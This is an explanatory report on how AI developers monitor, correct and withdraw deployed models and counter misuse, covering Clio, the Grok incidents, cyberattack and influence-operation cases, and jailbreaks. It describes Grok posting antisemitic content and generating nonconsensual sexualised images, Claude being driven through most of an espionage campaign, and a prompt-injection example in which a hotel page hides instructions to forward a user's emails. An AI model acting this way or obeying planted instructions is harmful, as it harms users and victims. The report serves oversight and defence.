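1. A Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
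4. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description reveals private information.

Clio shows an analyst a map of topics and their sizes, so the analyst can spot something odd without knowing in advance what to look for. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used the new ability, and adjusted its safeguards in response. The researchers estimated the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

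Anthropic tells users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues describe looser rules for safety investigations. In these, Anthropic omits the third and fifth steps, and a small number of authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. Without this exception, Anthropic could use Clio to detect a spam network but not to identify which accounts to close. The strongest privacy protections therefore apply to research on general usage but not to safety investigations. Anthropic does not penalise accounts automatically on the basis of Clio's groups alone.

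Clio is badly suited to rare events. If the 1,000 dangerous messages in the example above came from unrelated people who wanted different things, they would not form a group. Clio also cannot show that a kind of misuse is absent.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only the grouped results. When those results showed violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passed the grouped data to its safety staff.

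The pilot also showed that, in this kind of monitoring, the model reading the conversations will answer whatever question it gets, even one that doesn't fit. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault even in ordinary ones. It recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable". The group descriptions can also exaggerate safety problems, partly because the instructions encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly. These errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected that a badly worded question had made them misleading.

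Researchers disagree about whether Clio protects privacy well enough. Anthropic gave the pilot's results to specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that a determined attacker could get private information through all of Clio's layers of protection. They tested this on a local copy with invented medical conversations. Anthropic considers this general kind of attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most realistic today.

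The researchers prefer systems, such as Urania, with a mathematical guarantee that limits what the results can reveal about any one person. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees but found them difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions. The experiment shows that Clio's design does not rule out a leak, but the researchers did not attack Anthropic's own system or show that anyone has extracted a real user's secrets from it.

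### What developers say they monitor

Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. The table gives their findings for seven of the best-known. "Unclear" means that the framework makes an ambiguous or general commitment without explaining how the company carries it out.

| Developer | Monitors users | Monitors outputs | Channel for reporting problems | Pays outsiders for finding flaws |
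|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Unclear | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Unclear | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Unclear |

The frameworks also differ in what they cover. xAI describes classifiers for requests about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. Microsoft describes tools that detect jailbreaks and prompt injection. Meta's framework deals mainly with assessing risks before release.

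The table shows what companies have written down, so it is not a reliable way to rank their monitoring. Anthropic's framework does not mention monitoring users, yet the Clio paper describes the company tracing and removing networks of accounts. OpenAI lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among its tools after a launch, which is more specific than "unclear" suggests. A "yes" doesn't show what share of conversations a company checks, how many dangerous ones its classifiers miss or how long a flagged case waits for a reviewer, and an outsider would need those numbers to judge whether the monitoring works.

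Nor is there an agreed standard to compare companies against. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six kinds, according to what the developer wants to know:

- whether the product still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure provides a steady service
- how people and the product affect each other
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
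- whether it complies with laws and other rules
- what effects it has on society at large

Participants said they lacked trusted guidelines for any of this, and it was often unclear what to measure. To notice that a model's answers are getting worse, for example, a developer needs a record of how good they were and a set of correct answers to check them against. Many uses of a chatbot have no such set. Participants also mentioned commercial pressure, since customers may not pay for monitoring and a company may hurt its business by reporting its own incidents.

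The relationship between people and products made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, so Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it. This topic includes some of the harms that classifiers are least able to detect, such as gradual changes in a user's behaviour after months of using a flattering chatbot. The report records what experts chose to discuss, so it can't show how common each problem is, and it does not test any monitoring method.

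The participants did not settle who should do the monitoring. A company that builds a customer-service bot on another company's model sees its own customers' complaints but cannot see inside the model. The model's developer may know little about how the bot is used unless that company tells it. Monitoring is hardest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot inspect conversations on those machines and depends on outsiders to report what has gone wrong.

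## Ways to correct or withdraw a live product

Once a developer knows that a released product is failing, it has to choose how much of the product to change. A small correction may leave the fault in place, but a large one takes the product away from people for whom it was working well.

### Four stages of a correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a procedure, adapted from computer security, for restricting an AI model after release. The procedure was designed for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but most of it also applies to less serious faults.

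1. Preparation: the developer works out what could go wrong, decides what will trigger a correction, builds the tools and writes down who may use them. It also agrees with business customers what they will fall back on if the model disappears.
2. Monitoring and analysis: staff separate real incidents from false alarms and pass the serious ones to someone with authority to act.
3. Execution: staff judge the severity, contain the harm, alert customers and authorities, and repair the cause.
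4. Recovery and follow-up: the developer tests the repair, restores the service, compensates customers where necessary and finds out why it missed the fault.

Containing harm can take much less time than repairing its cause. If a user is getting a model's help to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can close the account in seconds. Changing the model so that it refuses the next person may take weeks, including testing that the change has not created a new fault. If the first user has already circulated the design, closing the account will not contain the harm, but the repair is still worth making.

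Developers have since adopted several of these proposals, though not necessarily because of this paper. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on triage, investigation, response and external reporting, and another on who is responsible for managing risk. The framework from xAI (2025), which develops the Grok chatbot, assigns "risk owners" to watch for critical incidents and lists four steps for an imminent threat: notify law enforcement, revoke accounts, temporarily shut the system down, and hold a postmortem. Both companies also reserve some abilities for vetted users, which lets them cut off the public without cutting off everyone.

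Other proposals have made less progress. xAI says that it "may" take each of its four steps, so it could comply without taking any. Its numerical thresholds, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions, apply only to release. xAI would decide on a shutdown by judging whether continuing would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe. It does not mention fallback arrangements for business customers.

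### From a prompt edit to withdrawal

The table lists corrections roughly from narrowest to broadest. The times are approximate and apply only if the developer built the necessary controls in advance.

| Correction | Speed | Side effects | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | May change unrelated answers for every user | Behaviour that persists despite instructions |
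| Add a filter | Minutes for a list of phrases; days or more for a new classifier | Blocks some innocent requests | Harm in ordinary-looking language |
| Limit use | Minutes | Interrupts heavy but legitimate users | Harm from a single answer |
| Disable a feature | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses the feature | Faults elsewhere in the product |
| Restrict by user or country | Seconds for an account; hours for a country | Locks out innocent people | Users who return under another name or hide their location |
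| Roll back the model | Minutes to hours if the old version is ready to run | Loses improvements; may break software built for the new version | Faults that the old version shares |
| Withdraw the product | Minutes to switch off; much longer to help customers move | Everyone loses the service | Harm already done; copies that others hold |

A system prompt is just more text in the model's input, and the model may give it too little weight when a user argues against it or a web page contradicts it. Prompt edits are therefore better for correcting unwanted tendencies than for enforcing absolute prohibitions. A filter is separate from the model, so a user who has persuaded the model to answer still has to get the answer past the filter. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic filtering where one answer could do irreversible damage, because a person would intervene too late.

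Limits on use reduce the number of failures, and sometimes their likelihood. In February 2023 Microsoft restricted its new Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation because it tended to behave strangely in long ones. The limit ended long sessions both for people who had been provoking the chatbot and for people who had been using it for research. A developer can also cap the number of requests per hour, which hampers a spam network but hardly affects someone who needs only one dangerous recipe.

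Disabling a feature works when the harm depends on that feature. A coding agent that can't delete files may still write bad code, but it can't erase a customer's records. xAI made this kind of correction in January 2026 when it restricted Grok's image editing.

Companies usually restrict a product by country in response to a legal order. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, after a breach had exposed conversations and payment information. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring. The block satisfied the regulator but did not protect people elsewhere, who faced the same privacy problems until OpenAI fixed them.

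Rolling back to an earlier version is attractive because the developer already knows how that version behaves in public. OpenAI did this to remove a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A rollback helps only if the new version introduced the fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also withdrawing earlier versions when nobody knows whether they share the fault.

Withdrawal can last a few hours or be permanent. The developer may stop offering the model, cut power to the machines that run it, destroy it, or promise not to release it again without an independent review. OpenAI took its tool for detecting AI-written text offline because it was not accurate enough, a problem that filters could not have fixed.

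### Severity and authority

Developers sort incidents by severity so that staff know how fast to act and whom to wake. O'Brien and colleagues mention the usual grades of low, medium, high and critical but leave developers to define them. A company might use a scale like this:

| Severity | Example | First response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The chatbot gives last year's opening hours for a museum | Log it and repair it in the next update | Product team |
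| Medium | A new prompt makes it raise politics in unrelated conversations | Restore the old prompt | Engineer on call |
| High | An agent deletes some customers' files | Disable its access to files | Head of the incident team on duty |
| Critical | A repeatable jailbreak yields working instructions for a biological weapon | Block the subject, or shut the model down if the block fails | Head of the incident team on duty, without waiting for executives |

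O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the last entry with an invented case. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 per cent of a model's answers are unrelated to the questions. An automatic limit shuts out all but a few essential customers, who keep receiving the unrelated answers. By 5 a.m. the team on duty has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down. Without that plan, the leader would have had to choose between waiting and exceeding their authority.

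Companies can give this authority to more employees. Toyota let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord, and Amazon let customer-service staff remove defective products from sale. Wider authority reduces missed emergencies but increases unnecessary stops. Automatic shutdowns are faster still, but if user complaints can trigger them, pranksters can cause a shutdown by filing false complaints.

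An hour of unnecessary downtime is usually easier to repair than an hour of serious harm, so it makes sense to let a junior employee stop a product but allow only senior people to restart it. Less urgent decisions can involve more people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for advanced models, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That process suits launch planning but is too slow for an emergency at night. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August.

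### Customers who depend on the model

Shutting down a product with a rare fault mostly stops conversations that would have gone well. The product from earlier sections handles 10 million conversations a day and fails in one of every 100,000. Switching it off for a day prevents 100 failures and cancels 9,999,900 good conversations. This does more good than harm only if one failure is worse than the loss of about 100,000 ordinary conversations, which is true of encouraging someone to commit suicide but not of recommending a closed restaurant. If the developer can confine the shutdown to the 1 per cent of conversations in which the fault occurs, it cancels only about 1,000 good conversations for each failure it prevents, so many more faults justify it.

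Withdrawing a model can do more harm when businesses rely on it. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinner can look up a recipe instead, but a clinic that has built its appointment system on the same model may be unable to book patients. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. A shutdown also gives customers a reason to move to a competitor, which may be less careful. Tay and Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing, were easier to withdraw because few businesses had time to come to rely on them. Tay was online for only 16 hours and Galactica for three days.

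Developers can lower this cost in advance by writing contracts that allow emergency restrictions, exclude those restrictions from uptime guarantees, and require safety-critical customers to keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. However, a customer may never test its fallback, and an older model may have the same fault. During an incident, the developer can keep the service open to an approved list of essential customers. O'Brien and colleagues describe a case in which the developer cuts off the approved customers too, because attackers could break into their accounts.

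### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers people who mention it on the social network X, so its mistakes appear in public. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI says that a change to other code also began adding old instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Grok then praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

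xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and began investigating. It disabled Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update, while its other Grok services kept running. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported that Grok could still generate images on X after losing its text replies. The company deleted posts and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

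xAI disabled the replies at least three hours after noticing the problem. Its engineers could have switched them off before finding the cause, which would have shortened the incident. Waiting becomes harder to justify as the posts multiply, though it might be reasonable if the first few look like an isolated prank.

To find the cause, the engineers removed parts of the prompt and checked whether the behaviour changed. They blamed three instructions: to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that these instructions led Grok to repeat the hatred in a thread instead of refusing. xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the threads that had triggered the behaviour, and restored the service.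 Late on 11 July it published an apology, a timeline and the lines it blamed, and said it would publish the new prompt.

Outsiders could check only part of this account. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Willison pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. That is consistent with the line having come from old code, but it also means that the public record had not shown the full prompt Grok was running on. He recommended that xAI update the record automatically whenever it changed a live prompt.

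xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model. The timing and the engineers' experiments support the claim that the instructions set it off. But none of the three instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler, and Engadget notes that Grok sometimes brought up Nazism unprompted. The model turned a request for bluntness into antisemitism, so it is hard to acquit it entirely. The revised prompt also kept some of the earlier approach. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* reports, it still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided that it had solid evidence for them.

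Within days, the first incident helped cause another. Deleting the original posts could not remove the "MechaHitler" jokes from the rest of the internet. Willison (2025) records that when people asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes and adopted the name. When asked for its opinions, it sometimes looked up Musk's. xAI told it in the prompt not to rely on outside sources about its own identity, then had to add that this applied "even when asked".

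xAI had already had two warnings about its control of prompts. In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, without asking anyone for approval, according to Fortune (2025). In May someone got round the company's review process and made another unauthorised change. Neowin reports that xAI responded by promising stricter review and publishing its prompts. In July the instructions entered through a change to other code, which a review confined to prompt edits could easily miss.

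Google had a less drastic option in May 2024, soon after it gave American users AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Some summaries recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks, advice taken from a forum joke and a satirical article. Google kept the product running but showed summaries for fewer kinds of search and limited their use of satire and forum posts. This was possible because many of the worst answers came from recognisable kinds of question and source. Google also had a good fallback, since a search without a summary still returned the usual links. Grok's replies could go wrong in any thread and had no such fallback.

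### The responses that reach the news

Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations respond to AI incidents more generally. They collected 9,705 entries from three databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, with one news article for each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the responses that each article described, then gave 6,893 of the entries up to five labels each from a list of 32 kinds of response. The researchers made this list by adding nine kinds they found in the articles, such as lawsuits, compensation and denial, to an existing list of 23.

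Investigation was the most common response, appearing in about 33 per cent of the classified entries. Reporting the incident came next, at 31 per cent, and action by courts or the police appeared in 24 per cent. Restrictions on a system or its use, which include most of the corrections in this section, appeared in 20 to 25 per cent, depending on the database. Explicit denial or avoidance appeared in 3 to 4 per cent.

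Developers may correct their products more often than the low figure for restrictions suggests, because journalists hear about lawsuits but rarely about an engineer who edits a prompt. A company that avoids a problem by staying silent may also never appear in an article. The same event can appear in more than one of the databases. When two people independently labelled 300 of the entries, the model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other, so the labels are reasonably consistent. However, the people and the model had only the names of the labels, not definitions, so the boundary between "restriction" and "incident response" is uncertain. The researchers did not check whether companies did what they announced, or whether it worked.

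### Open-weight models

All the corrections described so far require the developer to control the computers that run the model. The developer loses this control over copies of the model when it releases the weights for download or when someone steals them. It cannot then change the system prompts of people running those copies, close their accounts or make them install a safer version. When Meta withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica in 2022, the weights remained available. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable.

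A developer can still publish a repaired version, warn users and ask websites to stop distributing the old one. These steps help people who want a safe product, but they do little to stop a criminal who prefers the faulty version and can remove any filter that came with it.

Running a large model for many users takes more hardware than most people own, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the cloud companies renting out that hardware could help to identify and stop harmful services. This would work best against large operations. It would not reach someone running a small model on a laptop, and small models become more capable every year.

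Users can keep their own copies of open weights, which makes the model hard to correct but also protects them from losing it. A clinic with its own copy does not lose its appointment system when the developer withdraws the model or goes bankrupt. For most faults, such as poor translations, this protection may be worth more than the ability to recall the model. It is not worth more when a model could help someone cause mass deaths, because the developer could not contain the model after the danger was discovered. The developer therefore has to decide whether to release the weights based on prior tests, which can miss rare failures. It can reduce this risk by first offering the model through its own servers for some months, when the model can still be withdrawn.

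## Misuse: coordinated operations and mass abuse of a feature

Developers have to stop coordinated operations and mass abuse of a feature in different ways. In a coordinated operation, such as a gang using a chatbot to help extort money from hospitals, a few skilled people hide their purpose and rely on abilities that honest users also need, like coding and translation. Mass abuse involves a crowd of people, for example those who use an image editor to undress strangers. Most of them openly ask for what they want and the product grants it, so the developer's best remedy is to change the feature.

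| Response | Against a coordinated operation | Against mass abuse of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ban accounts | Interrupts the work, though the operators may return | Too slow, since each user may need only one request |
| Restrict the feature | Hurts honest users, who need the same abilities | Takes away the means at once |
| Investigate the people involved | Can uncover more accounts and victims | Mostly finds people with no connection to each other |
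| Warn victims | Can limit the damage while the attack continues | Helps people get images removed, usually after others have seen them |
| Tell other developers | Lets them search for the same operators | Lets them check their own products for the same weakness |

### How investigators work

An investigation usually starts with a flagged conversation or a tip from outside. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting on the scheme, then used information from other organisations to find more.

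Investigators link accounts through shared traits, such as payment details, working hours or repeated phrases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several ChatGPT accounts that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. Their users wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and were active mostly during mainland business hours. Neither clue proves much alone, since many people in Hong Kong can write simplified characters. OpenAI concluded only that the operation was "likely" of Chinese origin.

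Intent is harder to judge, because skilled operators supply an innocent explanation. A criminal in another of Anthropic's cases claimed to be testing companies' security under contract. That might seem plausible from one message, but it doesn't explain why a security tester would need ransom notes. Some workers in a Cambodian romance scam were less careful, and told ChatGPT that their occupation was "scammer" when they asked it for tax advice.

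Once investigators are confident, they ban the accounts and pass what they learned to the people who build classifiers. They may also warn victims and share indicators, which are traces of an operation that others can search for, such as web domains or email addresses. Sharing helps because each company sees only its own logs. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company used a report from Anthropic to link an influence campaign on Claude to a group it had disrupted the year before.

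Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly identifies a security consultant as a thief and others copy the ban, the consultant loses access to several products at once. The other developers can reduce this risk by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude

The criminal with the cover story used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic estimated that the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, but Anthropic gives no figure for what victims paid.

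Anthropic banned the accounts, shared indicators with partners and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. The criminal had already attacked many organisations before Anthropic had such a classifier.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and that November it published an account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in some cases, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss says in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* that the group pretended to be a security company doing defensive tests. Claude carried out 80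 to 90 per cent of the operation on its own.

That percentage measures how much of the work Claude did. It doesn't show how many of the break-ins would have failed without Claude, because a state-sponsored group could have hired people to do that work instead. The clearest change is that a few operators could attempt work that would otherwise have needed a larger team.

Anthropic also notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with governments and other companies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Such warnings are essential because a ban removes only the attacker's access to the AI, and any stolen passwords keep working until the victim changes them.

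### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two propaganda campaigns that worked through invented people and institutions.

The Russian campaign ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, with a fictitious leader called Mia Clark. The local researchers it recruited wrote most of the center's material and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

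They also used AI to make fakes, some of which had visible effects. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company appeared to say the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. The operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After the story reached Poland, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

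The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. But the campaign's social media comments attracted few likes or replies.

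OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6, and most get a 1 or 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, which is easier to observe than whether anyone changed their mind. A government's denial counts as evidence of impact, although it may also persuade people that the story is false. The operators' reports are unreliable too. OpenAI found that the Russian operators had claimed credit for events they had not caused.

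A high rating also isn't necessarily due to AI. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians were using AI as a shortcut, which helped get them caught. He thought AI mattered more to the Iranians, because it gave them prose that legitimate outlets would publish.

### Do bans work?

A ban reliably stops one account, but whether it stops the operation depends on how easily the operators can return, what other tools they have and how much they needed the product.

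Some operators return after being exposed. OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign called "Stop News" in October 2024, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operators came back to ChatGPT and also used other companies' tools to make videos. Their main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Their YouTube channel did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that the videos had spread further.

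The campaign's failure to find an audience is weak evidence that bans work, because its audience was probably small before them. OpenAI originally rated the campaign 3, partly because British websites seemed to be working with it. Researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to add material without permission, and OpenAI lowered the rating to 2. The evidence that exposure changed the operators' methods is stronger. The French agency VIGINUM found that the operators used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published reports on the campaign.

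A well-funded group may not need to return to a developer's product to continue its operation. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider effort seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It also used AI models running on the group's own computers, outside any developer's control.

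Banning such a user can also deprive the developer of information. OpenAI learned about the Chinese and Russian operations partly because the people running them used ChatGPT for office work. Watching an account briefly before banning it may be justified if its owner only edits memos, particularly if this would reveal more of the network. Waiting is much harder to justify when the owner is using the account to help extort money from a hospital, because each day of delay could mean another victim.

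Published threat reports can't show how well bans work, because they describe only the operations that investigators caught. A developer that catches 40 operations in a year might have caught 40 out of 50 or 40 out of 4,000. The operators it misses are probably more careful than those who openly tell a chatbot that they run scams. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks to biological misuse, but it can't show how common misuse is in any of them. A developer could estimate its catch rate by paying testers to run harmless imitations of these operations and counting how many its investigators find.

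Developers also choose what to publish, and they sometimes have a stake in the operations they report. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-linked campaign that criticised American data centres and a related group of accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI had a commercial interest in exposing both. But it reported finding no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, which makes the account more credible.

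Some of the damage also remains after the accounts are gone. The Iranian campaign's articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026. One outlet, the Middle East Monitor, has since removed the fake authors' pages, but posts by another fake author were still on the American site Daily Kos when NPR reported the story.

Overall, bans are worthwhile because they take little effort and interrupt attacks that are under way. They are most effective against people who depend on the product and have no good substitute. As open-weight models improve, fewer skilled operators will lack a good substitute.

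### Grok and the undressing of strangers

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit posted pictures with Grok. People soon asked the chatbot to undress women and children in photographs, and it often complied in public replies. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that a picture and a few words were enough, so users didn't need a jailbreak.

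The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that it produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

The campaign group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images. Its figure of 23,000 for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised and did not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, which is a narrower legal category. Even if only a small fraction of the 3 million sexualised images showed real people who had not consented,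 the number of abusive images would be very large.

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's first response, an early January statement in which its safety account warned of consequences for anyone who used Grok to make illegal content. These users deserve punishment, but X could not have contained the abuse by pursuing them one at a time. Three million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day. At 30 seconds per image and six hours of reviewing per person, X would have needed about 380 reviewers every day, and they would have seen each image only after Grok had generated it. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

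Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, and on 9 January it limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. This meant that fewer people could abuse the feature and that those who still could were easier to identify, but subscribers could still generate undressed images of anyone. Non-subscribers could still use the separate Grok app. The British government complained that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

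Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that it was blocking the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. This was X's first response aimed at what the feature could do. The company could have suspended image editing while it built the block. At the estimated rate, each day of delay before the subscriber limit allowed about 270,000 more sexualised images, while a suspension would have done little more than inconvenience other users.

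The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that, despite the new restrictions, Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said that those people had not consented. Refusing such a request doesn't require guessing the user's intent, because the user has already admitted the abuse.

### The legal outcome so far

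Ofcom had not reached a decision by its latest update, on 14 October 2026. It had demanded information from X, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that it planned to test X and Grok in February and March using accounts it controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) now focuses on whether X protected people from illegal content. The regulator has set aside its work on child-safety duties for now, after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography and was not directly related to the Grok reports.

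If Ofcom finds evidence of a breach, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other but generally not those that a chatbot makes for one person in private. Ofcom could therefore investigate X but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. Since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, and that law applies to the person who makes the request. Britain's data protection regulator separately began investigating X and xAI on 3 February, including whether Grok had adequate safeguards.

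The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok in its annual risk reports, since the chatbot is part of the platform or closely tied to it. None of X's three reports did so, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

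An EU ban on AI tools for making such images took effect in early December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old one. Her argument is strong for Grok on X. But an undressing app with no link to a large platform would not be subject to the Digital Services Act's risk-assessment duties, so the ban covers products that better enforcement would not have reached.

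In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop producing and distributing the images. Private plaintiffs have also sued. Vergnolle cites a complaint that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails" and an accusation that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. The training accusation is more serious because, if true, xAI would have to correct the model itself as well as the feature on X.

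## Adversarial probing by users, researchers and attackers

Some users look for ways around a product's refusals, though the people who used Grok to undress strangers in images did not have to defeat a safeguard. Other people plant instructions that make the product act against its user. Developers have faced such probing since Tay, and much of it comes from people who mean no harm.

### Jailbreaks, injections and extracted prompts

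A jailbreak changes how a request looks to the model without changing what the user wants. The user may wrap the request in a story, spread it over many messages or disguise its wording. The American think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets forbidden answers to many different requests. An early example was "Do Anything Now", a text that ChatGPT's first users could add to almost any question.

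In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. Suppose a user asks a browsing agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains hidden instructions to forward the user's emails. The model receives the request and the page as one stream of text, so it can treat the hidden instructions as the user's, and the user may never notice.

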